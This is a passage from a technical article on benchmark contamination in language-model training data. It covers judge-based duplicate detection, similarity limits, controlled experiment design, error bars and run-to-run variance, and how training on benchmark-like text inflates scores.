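Spiesberger and colleagues used the same two steps on a larger scale than earlier studies. Their 260 gigabytes of text was a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data plus all of its post-training data. For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, a judge model checked 100 matches from each of five datasets, either the closest 100 or a random 100 from the closest 0.1%. A stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge flagged.

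Among the closest matches, they found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates. They also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark. The Olmo team has since fixed this. A plain text match would have found these copies, so presumably nobody had checked the dataset against ZebraLogic.

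The share of test questions found to have duplicates depends on how many of the closest matches the judge checks. If they had checked only the closest match, Spiesberger and colleagues would have found duplicates for 28.4% of CodeForces problems instead of 75.9%. For MBPP, checking the closest match was enough to find duplicates for 90% of the problems. Yang and colleagues checked only the closest match in several of their searches, so their counts are probably too low.

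But reading further also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. In a check against human labels, Spiesberger and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of pairs that were not duplicates. If such errors were independent, a test question with 100 distinct matches would receive at least one false flag with a probability of

$$1 - 0.945^{100} \approx 0.997$$

Using the first judge alone could therefore make almost any benchmark appear fully contaminated, and the finding for all MBPP problems relies heavily on the second model's recheck. The result is still credible because false flags can't explain a figure of 90% for the closest matches. For CodeForces, the judge flagged none of the unrelated pairs in the human check. Spiesberger and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates.

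A researcher with only 1,000 retrieved questions can check them more thoroughly. Comparing each one with the 50 most similar test questions takes 50,000 judgements, and comparing each one with every question in a 500-question benchmark takes 500,000.

### What a judge leaves behind

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 retrieved questions are duplicates. A judge that misses 16.5% of duplicates and wrongly flags 5.5% of the other questions will leave 66 duplicates and 567 distinct questions. Duplicates then make up 66 of 633 questions, or 10.4%. In general, if $d$ is the initial share of duplicates, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the rate of false flags, the share that remains is

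$$\frac{dm}{dm + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

The 16.5% is the rate at which Spiesberger and colleagues' judge missed the harder kind of MBPP duplicate, in which the test task is part of a larger one. For example, one training item asks for a list of all the elements that two lists share, while the MBPP exercise asks only whether they share any. The judge recognised at least 96% of pairs with the same task in different words. It did worst on CodeForces problems that were part of a larger task, where it missed 30.4%. The table applies each miss rate to the 400 duplicates, with 5.5% false flags throughout:

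| Kind of duplicate | Missed | Duplicates left | Questions left | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task in different words | 4% | 16 | 583 | 2.7% |
| Part of a larger task, MBPP | 16.5% | 66 | 633 | 10.4% |
| Part of a larger task, CodeForces | 30.4% | 122 | 689 | 17.7% |

The miss rates are rough because humans checked only 20 to 23 pairs of most kinds. Even so, a set that began with 40% duplicates can easily keep several percent after careful cleaning. The same judge would leave almost none in a set that began with 4 duplicates in 10,000, so a filter's results on ordinary training data are weak evidence of how well it will work on a retrieved set.

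A second judge can reduce either kind of error, depending on how the researcher combines the verdicts. Spiesberger and colleagues kept a flag only if the stronger model agreed, which suits a survey of contamination because it avoids overstating the problem. For cleaning a training set, it is usually better to remove a question if either judge flags it. If their errors were independent, two judges with the MBPP rates would miss 2.7% of the harder duplicates and discard 10.7% of the distinct questions. Two language models probably make some of the same errors, so the real improvement would be smaller.

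Judging every shortlisted pair with a strong model takes too much computation when the pool is very large, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller models on the judge's labels. On new pairs, the smaller models found 89% of the MBPP duplicates and 84% of the CodeForces duplicates, with a precision of about 97%. These figures measure agreement with the judge, so they don't reflect any mistakes the smaller models learned from it.

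### An upper limit on similarity

Another option is to drop every retrieved question whose similarity to any test question exceeds a fixed limit. This needs no judge, and it removes copies above the limit that a judge would miss. But it also removes the distinct questions closest to the test, which may be the most instructive in the pool. In the mathematics collections, a limit of 0.80 removed twelve times as many questions as the judge-based rule.

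A similarity limit doesn't guarantee a clean set either. In Spiesberger and colleagues' programming data, duplicates made up 60–85% of the pairs with similarities above 0.8 and less than 1% of those below about 0.35, with a steep rise between 0.4 and 0.7. A limit of 0.8 would leave many duplicates, while one of 0.35 would remove nearly all of them but leave few closely related exercises to train on.

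A strict similarity limit can also make the test unfairly hard. The training pool would probably contain some distinct questions close to a new question written for the benchmark. The limit removes such neighbours for every test question, so the score may understate how well the model would do on the new question.

Reporting results at several limits, such as 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, makes sense because every limit involves this trade-off. After applying each limit, the researcher refills the set to 1,000 from further down the ranking and asks a judge to estimate the share of duplicates. If a gain disappears between 0.95 and 0.85, copies may have caused it, but so may the distinct questions that the stricter limit also removed. The judge's estimates help distinguish these explanations. If both sets contain about 2% duplicates, losing copies is unlikely to explain why the gain disappeared.

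### Why an unchanged score is weak evidence

One way to estimate the effect of contamination is to train with and without a filter and compare the scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* did this and found that filtering lowered the average only from 62.5 to 62.3. But the filter matched runs of 8 to 13 words, which left reworded copies in both training sets, so the comparison doesn't measure their effect.

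Let $b$ be the score without any copies, $e$ the number of points that exact copies add, and $s$ the number that semantic duplicates add. If these effects simply add up, the comparison gives

$$(b + e + s) - (b + s) = e$$

The difference of 0.2 points therefore estimates only $e$. The contribution of semantic duplicates, $s$, cancels out, so the difference would be the same whether $s$ was zero or five points. The effect on one of the ten benchmarks could also be larger than the average.

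Because the researchers knew that word matching can't detect rephrased text, they did not filter their second pool, Nemotron-CC. That pool includes 1.9 trillion tokens of text that language models had rephrased, so it may well contain more reworded test questions than the first pool.

A similar comparison accompanies *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a collection of training text in 36 languages. Its developers filtered the English originals before translating them, which is the right order because a translated test question no longer matches the English one. They then trained a small model with and without the filter to check that removing the flagged documents had no measurable effect. But the filter flagged only 0.0002% of documents, and removing so few is unlikely to change the scores much, even if the remaining text contains many reworded test questions.

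To estimate $s$, the researcher needs two training sets of the same size. One keeps the semantic duplicates that a judge has found, and the other replaces them with distinct questions of similar rank.

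## Designing the comparison

A gain on the benchmark can have several causes at once. To separate them, the researcher trains several models whose training sets differ in one respect at a time.

### Five groups

| Group | Training set of 1,000 items | What its lead over the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | |
| Random baseline | Random items from the pool | Training on anything, including practice with the answer format |
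| Same-subject set | Random items from the benchmark's subject | Practice in the subject |
| Cleaned retrieved set | The items closest to the seeds, without duplicates | Closeness to the benchmark's questions |
| Duplicated set | The cleaned set, with 50 items swapped for known duplicates | Contamination of a known amount |

Suppose the five groups score 40%, 44%, 48%, 50% and 59%. If a study reports only the untrained model (40%) and the model trained on the cleaned retrieved set (50%), retrieval appears to add 10 points, but the search itself added only 2. Even those 2 points are uncertain, because the cleaning may have missed some duplicates. If 5% duplicates add 9 points and the effect is proportional to the number of duplicates, a missed 1% would add 1.8 points.

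Nayak and colleagues note that studies of data selection often leave out the untrained model as a comparison. In some of their own experiments, even the strongest selection method failed to beat it. For their random baseline, they drew three different sets and trained one model on each, so the average does not depend on a single draw.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026), a study that trained models to reason in Greek, reached a different conclusion because it included a random baseline. It ranked 62,562 worked solutions by how much actual reasoning each contained and trained a model on the top 15,607. That model scored 69.5, the same as one trained on the full collection, but a model trained on a random 15,607 scored 69.0. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had predicted in writing that selection would win by more than 2 points. Without the random baseline, the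 match with the full collection could easily have passed for proof that the selection had found the useful quarter.

Apart from how their questions were chosen, the training sets should match, including in the source of the worked solutions. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of MuSR mysteries, solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5 brought accuracy to 86–87%, while solutions from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini brought it to 81–83%. If the retrieved questions come with better solutions than the random ones, a difference of that size can look like an effect of retrieval.

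### Seen, unseen and control questions

Each group needs scores on three sets of questions: the *seen* half of the benchmark, which supplies the seeds and any deliberate duplicates; the *unseen* half, which supplies neither; and a control benchmark, which tests the same skill with questions from other authors. A rise on the seen half alone suggests that the model learned particular questions. If both halves rise and the control doesn't, the gain is specific to the benchmark, a pattern that Spiesberger and colleagues call *shallow generalization*. If all three rise, the model has probably learned something broader.

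With $U$ for the score on the unseen half and $C$ for the score on the control, the benchmark-specific gain from retrieval is

$$(U_{\text{retrieved}} - U_{\text{random}}) - (C_{\text{retrieved}} - C_{\text{random}})$$

If retrieval adds 8 points on the unseen half and 3 on the control, 5 points of the gain are specific to the benchmark. This subtraction only makes sense if scores on both tests rise by about the same amount when the model improves. The untrained model therefore has to score well above chance on the control, because scores on a test that is far too hard stay flat even when the model improves.

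For an old public benchmark there may be no unseen half, because the model has already met all of it in earlier training. Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, therefore wrote new questions to match one category of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. They accepted the new set only after four tests had failed to tell it from the original:

- Models that predate TruthfulQA scored about the same on both sets.
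- The average similarity between embeddings was compatible with a common origin.
- A classifier trained to separate the sets was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
- People who saw two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, against 33.3% by chance.

Some of the twenty models then tested scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions. However, the matching tests were not very sensitive. For one of the older models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was 8 points, so the test could have missed a sizeable mismatch. A question set like this also can't serve as a control benchmark, because it deliberately copies the original's conventions as well as its subject.

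### Training on duplicates and on near neighbours

Spiesberger and colleagues used most of this design on three benchmarks. They split each in half, trained Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of the seen half, and tested it on both halves and a control. For comparison, they trained it on the nearest non-duplicates from its own training data.

The researchers made the semantic duplicates differently for each benchmark. A program builds each MuSR mystery from a tree of facts about two suspects, so they had the program write a new story from the same tree, or from one with some irrelevant branches changed. For ZebraLogic's grid puzzles, they reworded the clues, shuffled them, or swapped categories such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they had a language model reword the exercises and write alternative Python solutions, then checked the solutions by running the tests.

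| Training set | Seen half (%) | Unseen half (%) | Control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MuSR** (control: TrueDetective) | | | |
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| Semantic duplicates, three versions | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
| Nearest non-duplicates, two sources | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| **ZebraLogic** (control: ARC-Challenge) | | | |
| None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
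| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| Semantic duplicates, reworded only | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| Semantic duplicates, all three changes | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| Nearest non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| **MBPP** (control: HumanEval) | | | |
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Nearest non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

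On MuSR, semantic duplicates worked as well as exact ones and helped equally on mysteries the model had not seen. On ZebraLogic they barely helped, and the most heavily altered versions hurt performance. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the three changes together moved the puzzles and their solutions too far from the test.

Because the nearest non-duplicates never helped much, they attribute the gains to duplication rather than similarity of topic. The comparison is weaker than it looks. The training data held nothing like a MuSR mystery, so even the highest-ranked neighbours were not very similar to one. ZebraLogic's neighbours were mostly far simpler puzzles, and training on them may have taught the model to stop reasoning too early, which would explain the fall from 36.9% to 22.9%.

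A duplicate of a seen mystery resembles the unseen mysteries only as another story from the same generator, with the same two suspects and the same kinds of clue. The 20-point gain on the unseen half therefore came from training on items that are similar to the scored questions but do not duplicate them. The experiment did not test training on fresh mysteries built from new trees. If those raised the unseen score just as much, copying benchmark items would not explain that part of the gain.

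### A realistic dose

Training on nothing but duplicates exaggerates what happens by accident. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also mixed a small number into ordinary training data, starting from three base models, which had been through pretraining but not the later stages. The clean set had 10,000 general training items. In the contaminated set, 500 of these made way for semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 in the seen half. A third set had four exact copies of each instead. After ten passes through the data, the accuracies were:

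| Model and half | Before | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, seen | 49.9 | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, unseen | 49.8 | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, seen | 55.4 | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3 8B, unseen | 51.2 | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, seen | 55.5 | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, unseen | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On the unseen half, semantic duplicates put the models 11.4, 9.9 and 11.4 points ahead of the clean runs. Olmo's 11.4-point lead depends on when training stopped. After five passes, its contaminated run had no lead, scoring 56.5% against the clean run's 57.4%. Over the next five, the contaminated run gained 5.9 points and the clean run lost 6.4. The contaminated run's final score is only 5 points above the clean run's score at five passes. A researcher could therefore change the result by choosing when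 to stop, so the stopping point should be set before training or chosen using a separate set of questions.

The dose matches the rate estimated for MBPP, which is probably an extreme case. All 125 mysteries in the seen half had duplicates, which together made up 5% of the training set. That share would be very unusual in a random sample of web text, but a retrieved set could easily contain as much, even after cleaning.

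The clean set contained no mysteries, so the gap here also includes the benefit of practising on any mysteries. Guessing between two suspects would score 50% on average, and Olmo's clean run ended almost exactly there.

Training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) compared models trained on general instructions mixed with leaked benchmark questions, each repeated three times, with clean models trained on equally many items. On questions outside the leaked set, Llama 3 trained on leaked questions scored 92.8% on TruthfulQA, compared with 45.2% for the clean model, and 66.9% on MMLU, compared with 54.9%. Two other models gained 31 and 59 points on TruthfulQA but only about 7 on MMLU.

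The contrast between TruthfulQA and MMLU makes sense because the right answer in TruthfulQA is usually the one that rejects a popular belief, and a model can learn that habit from a few examples. MMLU covers dozens of subjects with less in common, and some of its gain may come from near-duplicate questions within the benchmark that end up on both sides of a random split.

### Are the gains shallow?

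There is good evidence that gains spread within a benchmark, but much weaker evidence that they don't extend beyond it, because none of the three controls clearly supports the second claim.

TrueDetective is too hard for Olmo 3. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its score is $p = k + (1-k)g$, so

$$k = \frac{p - g}{1 - g}$$

Guessing gives about 24% on TrueDetective, so a score of 28.3% means that the model knows about 6% of the answers. On MuSR, the same calculation gives 32% before training and about 75% after. A model could become much better at simple two-suspect mysteries and still do poorly on TrueDetective's harder ones. The control is also imprecise. If the scores are treated as independent, the printed standard errors imply that the change after training on exact duplicates could be anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain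 of 8, which is too wide a range to show that the score stayed flat.

ZebraLogic's control, ARC-Challenge, consists of school science questions. Practice on grid puzzles is unlikely to help with those, so the flat ARC-Challenge score is weak evidence about whether the model became better at logic. Olmo 3 had also already been trained on about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, so many puzzles in the half treated as unseen were not new to it. Scoring only the puzzles with no known copy in the training data would have given a cleaner test.

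HumanEval is the best of the three controls because it tests the same skill as MBPP and Olmo 3 starts at 55.3%, far above chance. Training with semantic duplicates raised the score to 67.0%. Taken at face value, this gain of 11.7 points, or about 19 of 164 problems, is transfer, and it is larger than the 7.2 points gained on unseen MBPP exercises.

The HumanEval score might have risen because some of the rewritten exercises duplicate HumanEval problems, so the researcher should search the training set for copies of the control as well. Better worked solutions alone don't explain the rise, because the score fell to 49.2% with the exact duplicates, whose solutions came from the same teacher. The variety of the rewritten exercises and programs may have helped. Whatever the cause, the only well-matched control went up, so the general claim that these gains are shallow is stronger than the data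 support. Spiesberger and colleagues call the flat controls only weak evidence against transfer.

### How large a gain has to be

A half of MuSR has 125 mysteries. With one answer each and an accuracy of 66%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.66 \times 0.34}{125}} \approx 0.042$$

or 4.2 percentage points. The difference between two such scores, taken as independent, has a standard error of 6.0 points. It must reach about 11.7 points, 1.96 standard errors, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

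Asking the model each question several times helps up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of a score on $n$ questions with $K$ answers each into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V_{\text{questions}} + \frac{V_{\text{answers}}}{K}\right)$$

$V_{\text{questions}}$ reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty for the model, and $V_{\text{answers}}$ how much its answers to the same question vary. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so $V_{\text{questions}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{answers}}$ is 1/6. With 125 questions, the standard error is then 4.5 points with one answer per question and 2.9 with eight. Reducing it below 2.6 points requires more questions, however many answers are sampled for each.

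A *paired comparison* gains precision without any extra questions. Two models tend to find the same questions easy, so the researcher looks at the difference on each question instead of comparing two averages. Here is an invented result for 125 questions:

| | Retrieved set right | Retrieved set wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Random baseline right** | 70 | 8 |
| **Random baseline wrong** | 18 | 29 |

The model trained on the retrieved set leads by 10 questions, or 8 points. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 6.0 points, and the lead is unconvincing. But the models disagree on only 26 questions. If $d_i$ is 1, 0 or −1 according to which model is right on question $i$, the standard error of the average difference is

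$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.20}{125}} \approx 0.040$$

so the same lead is now two standard errors and just passes the usual threshold. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the combined benefit of pairing and averaging for HumanEval. Without either, two models must differ by 11 points. With pairing alone the figure is 8, and with both it is 2 to 4.

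The same quantities tell the researcher how many questions to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the 5% level, the benchmark needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, \mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

questions. With a variance of 0.20, that is 157 questions for a difference of 10 points and 627 for one of 5. The target difference has to come from the study's purpose. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats an old warning from statistics against computing power from the difference already observed and using it to argue that the result is real.

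These formulas assume many independent questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using such normal-approximation error bars with fewer than a few hundred questions. The error bars fail most visibly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. A model that answers all 125 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, although its true accuracy could easily be 98%. For their realistic-dose experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues used a paired test that ranks the differences by size and doesn't assume they are normally distributed.

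Related questions are a bigger problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for shared passages.

### Training more than once

None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the items, which the computer derives from a number called the *random seed* (unrelated to seed questions). Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained the same model on the same data three times, changing only the random seed. It scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions. This spread was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it overturned five conclusions they had already written down.

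The standard deviation of the three scores was 4.4 points. With that much variation, a 90% chance of detecting the largest effect, 6.3 points, would require about 11 runs per group, and the same chance of detecting a 3.2-point effect would require about 40. But three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Formatting failures may also explain much of the low score, because the model omitted the requested answer line 41% of the time in that run, compared with 10% and 3% in the others.

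Other tasks are far more stable. The variances over five runs in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) correspond to standard deviations of about 4.3 points on one language-understanding task and 0.3 on another. The researcher therefore has to measure the spread on the benchmark being used. Adding test questions won't reduce this spread, and a short test leaves uncertainty that more runs can't remove.

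Spiesberger and colleagues mention no repeated runs, so their p-values account only for variation between questions. The agreement between three models gives some protection against chance differences between runs. If single-run scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of 6.2 points, and an 11-point gap in one model could be due to chance. The average gap over three independent models, 10.9 points, would be about three standard errors from zero. This makes an effect on unseen mysteries likely, but its size is still uncertain.

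Each repeated run should redo the selection as well as the training. If the researcher draws a new random baseline for each run but always trains on the same retrieved set, the results apply only to that set. Splitting the benchmark again for each run tests the method itself, because the search then starts from different seed questions.

Comparing two random baselines also helps check the error bars. If the analysis finds significant differences between random baselines too often, the error bars are too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study of changes in model behaviour, uses a similar null test, comparing samples that should not differ. It cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. It also fixes in advance how small a difference must be to count as none, as any claim that a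 control is flat requires.

### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat the search for copies and recompute the error bars without retraining anything. That requires:

- the seeds, the similarity measure, the selection rule, and a list of every training item with its similarity to the nearest test question;
- the judge's prompt and verdicts, the number of items removed, and an estimate from hand-checked pairs of how many duplicates remain;
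- the scores of all groups on the seen half, the unseen half and the control, with the chance level for each test;
- the result of every answer to every question in every run, including answers that the scoring program could not read;
- the plan written before training, with the stopping point, the smallest gain of interest, and the range that counts as no change on the control.

Question-level results matter most, because paired differences can't be recovered from averages. They would also let readers calculate the correct standard errors for the two halves of MuSR. The printed errors, about 2.1 points, fit 250 mysteries, but each half has only 125, for which the same formula gives 3.0 points. The formula also doesn't account for the model answering each question eight times, which should make the true error smaller.

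## How training on similar questions changes what a score means

If a model trained on a retrieved set with no duplicates still beats the random baseline on unseen benchmark questions, the gain is real. But people usually treat a benchmark score as a measure of something wider than the benchmark. For example, they take a score on 500 competition problems as a sign of how good a model is at mathematics. Training on questions chosen to resemble those 500 can raise the score by more than it raises the model's mathematical skill.

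### The argument in four steps

1. A benchmark is a small sample of the questions that belong to a skill.
2. The score is a good guide to the skill as long as performance on the sample rises and falls with performance on the other questions.
3. Retrieval gives the model extra practice on the topics, formats and levels of difficulty that are common in the benchmark, and little on those that the benchmark leaves out.
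4. The score can therefore rise more than the skill, even if the model never sees a test question or a duplicate of one.

Researchers in educational testing made this argument about schools first. In an interview with Education Week (2008), Daniel Koretz compared a test to a political poll, because both use a small sample to learn about something much larger. A poll of 1,000 voters works because the campaigns don't know whom the pollsters will call. If one campaign visited those 1,000 people at home, its poll numbers would improve much more than its share of the vote.

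Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, describe a test as a collection of performance elements, such as reading a graph or setting up an equation. Each element has a test weight, which is how much the score changes when performance on that element changes. It also has an inference weight, which is how much the element matters to the skill that people want to know about. As a simplification, let the score $T$ and the skill $K$ both be weighted sums of the performances $\pi_i$, with test weights $\lambda_i$ and inference weights $w_i$. Then training changes them by amounts that differ by

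$$\Delta T - \Delta K = \sum_i (\lambda_i - w_i)\,\Delta\pi_i$$

The gap is positive when training mostly improves the elements that the test overweights. Here is an invented example, in which the skill is solving counting problems and the last two columns give gains in percentage points:

| Kind of problem | Share of the skill | Share of the benchmark | Gain from random set | Gain from retrieved set |
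|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seating and other arrangements | 20% | 50% | 4 | 10 |
| Choosing committees | 20% | 30% | 4 | 6 |
| Dividing objects into groups | 20% | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Paths on a grid | 20% | 0% | 4 | 0 |
| Counting by recursion | 20% | 0% | 4 | 0 |

Both training sets improve the skill by 4 points. The random set raises the benchmark score by 4 points too, but the retrieved set raises it by 7.6. If practice on seating problems also helped with grid paths, the retrieved set would improve the skill by more, and the gap between the score gain and the skill gain would shrink. How much the score misleads depends on how well practice transfers, which the researcher set out to measure. No one can fill in the second column in real cases because, as Koretz and Béguin point out, people rarely specify in enough detail what a test stands for.

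Koretz and Béguin distinguish two kinds of preparation that inflate scores. In *reallocation*, teachers spend more time on tested topics and less on others. Pupils do get better at the tested topics, but the total score no longer represents the whole subject. In *coaching*, pupils learn to exploit details that don't matter. One preparation book for a Massachusetts exam advised them to memorise the side ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, because questions about right-angled triangles usually had whole-number answers. A similarity search can produce both effects unintentionally. Seed questions about right-angled triangles retrieve more questions about triangles, and if the seeds have whole-number sides, many of the retrieved questions probably will too.

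There is some evidence that schools respond to tests in this way. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014), a study of state tests in the United States, found that students did better on items about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, probably because teachers concentrated on what they expected to be tested.

### Matching nothing but word frequencies

For language models, researchers can test the argument directly by choosing training text that resembles a benchmark and then scoring the model on other benchmarks. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, used an extremely simple kind of resemblance, how often each word occurs. Their measure is the *unigram cross-entropy*

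$$H(Q,P) = -\sum_{w} Q(w)\,\log_2 P(w)$$

where $Q(w)$ is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word $w$ and $P(w)$ is its share of the training text. A word that makes up 1/1,024 of the training text costs 10 bits each time it occurs in the benchmark. If it were twice as common in the training text, it would cost 9. A lower total means a closer match. The measure ignores word order, so it gives a question and a shuffled list of the same words the same value.

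Kim and colleagues computed $Q$ from seven multiple-choice benchmarks of science and common sense. They kept the 20% of documents in a web collection that matched it best, and trained new models on 70 billion tokens from these. For comparison, they trained models on random documents from the same collection. With FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the averages over three runs were:

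| Model size | Seven targeted benchmarks: random → matched | Four other benchmarks: random → matched |
|---|---|---|
| 1.34 billion parameters | 59.1 → 61.9 | 42.6 → 43.4 |
| 3.33 billion parameters | 62.8 → 64.6 | 44.9 → 45.6 |

Most of the improvement was on the targeted benchmarks. Scores on the four others rose by 0.8 points in each case, which for the smaller model is less than the spread between runs. Kim and colleagues also varied how much text they kept from another web collection. The average on the seven targeted benchmarks rose at every step towards a closer match, while the average on the four others fluctuated without a trend.

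Word matching suggests that copied test questions explain little of these gains. Dropping the test items that shared a run of 13 words with the training text changed the gains by at most 0.05 points. Retraining without the matching documents in the second collection preserved 3.4 points of a 4.1-point gain. Reworded copies, which word matching can miss, could account for some of the remaining gain.

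The effect may be smaller in finished chat models. Kim and colleagues scored models straight after pretraining by checking which answer option the model assigned the highest probability, and familiar wording affects those probabilities directly. They leave open whether the effect survives later training.

### Dividing a gain into two parts

Subtracting the gain on a control benchmark from the gain on the target isolates the benchmark-specific part only under certain conditions. Let $g$ be the improvement in the skill. Let $s_T$ and $s_C$ be how strongly the targeted benchmark and the control respond to that improvement, and let $b_T$ and $b_C$ be whatever training adds to each score without improving the skill. The two gains are then

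$$\Delta T = s_T\,g + b_T, \qquad \Delta C = s_C\,g + b_C$$

In each formula, the first term is the skill-wide part and the second is the benchmark-specific part. Subtracting gives

$$\Delta T - \Delta C = b_T - b_C + (s_T - s_C)\,g$$

This equals $b_T$ if the two tests respond equally to the skill and training adds nothing specific to the control.

The estimate of the benchmark-specific gain is too high if improving the skill raises the target score more than the control score. If the target rises by 6 points and the control by 3 from better skill alone, the estimate is 3 points when the true value is zero. The estimate is too low if the control shares the target's conventions. If training adds 5 points to the target and, because both tests use the same answer format, 2 points to the control, the estimate is 3 points instead of 5.

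How much a score rises can also depend on how high it already is. A model that goes from 50% to 70% on a hard test may go only from 94% to 97% on an easy one, because it has little room left to improve. *ConStat* (2024), which presents a method for detecting contamination from scores, tested simpler comparisons in such cases. Comparing averages fails when one benchmark is harder than the other, and a linear correction fails when the relation between the scores is curved. Earlier training on the task also affects how models compare. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), two mathematics benchmarks ranked models quite differently until every model had been trained on the task.

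Schools use *audit tests* as controls. These cover the same subject as the main test but have few consequences. Koretz and Béguin note that suitable audit tests are often unavailable, that the scales differ, and that students may not try hard on a test that doesn't count. They propose putting audit items into the main test instead. Some would cover important content that the test usually omits, and others would present the usual content in an unfamiliar style. Benchmark makers could do the same. If training on a retrieved set raised scores on the ordinary questions but not on the unfamiliar versions, the model would probably have learned the benchmark's style. If scores failed to rise only on the omitted topics, the cause would more likely be the choice of topics.

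### Benchmark-targeted ranking at full length

The clearest large experiment is in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. Benchmark-targeted ranking, or BETR, keeps the web documents closest to a set of benchmark examples. The researchers aimed it once at ten core benchmarks and once at 39 others, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of the selected text. For comparison, they trained models on unselected text and on text from the DCLM-Baseline filter, and they scored every model on both groups:

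| Training text | Pool 1: ten core | Pool 1: 39 others | Pool 2: ten core | Pool 2: 39 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.9 | 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 | 46.3 | 65.9 | 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 | 67.5 | 48.5 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 | 66.6 | 50.6 |

In the first pool, targeting the ten core benchmarks raised their average from DCLM-Baseline's 64.8 to 66.5, while the average on the 39 others fell from 46.3 to 44.2. The second pool showed the same pattern. The researchers see this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target.

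The 1.7-point gain on the core benchmarks is unlikely to be due to chance. In ten shorter training runs that differed only in their random choices, the core average had a standard deviation of 0.24 points. The difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.34 points, a fifth of the gain. The researchers give no such figure for the other 39 benchmarks.

How much of the gain is benchmark-specific depends heavily on the comparison. Treating the 39 others as the control gives these estimates for BETR aimed at the ten:

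| Pool and comparison | Change on the ten | Change on the 39 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool 1, against DCLM-Baseline | +1.7 | −2.1 | 3.8 |
| Pool 1, against no selection | +3.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Pool 2, against DCLM-Baseline | +1.6 | −1.9 | 3.5 |
| Pool 2, against no selection | +2.6 | +3.5 | −0.9 |

In the comparisons with DCLM-Baseline, the estimated benchmark-specific part of the gain is larger than the whole gain. This can happen if training on the selected text made the model worse at other things. But DCLM-Baseline's makers tuned it on benchmarks, and the 39 other benchmarks come from the same project's evaluation suite, so some of the 2.1-point fall may reflect an advantage that DCLM-Baseline already had on those tests.

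The last row of the table is negative, so it cannot be a plain measurement of benchmark-specific gain. In the second pool, scores on the 39 other benchmarks improve more with better text. DCLM-Baseline raised their average by 5.4 points over no selection, but raised the average of the ten core benchmarks by only 1.0. Because these effects are so unequal, subtracting one change from the other gives weak evidence of a benchmark-specific gain. The reversal is firmer evidence, because if the switch from DCLM-Baseline to BETR had only improved a general ability, both averages should have risen, even if by different amounts.

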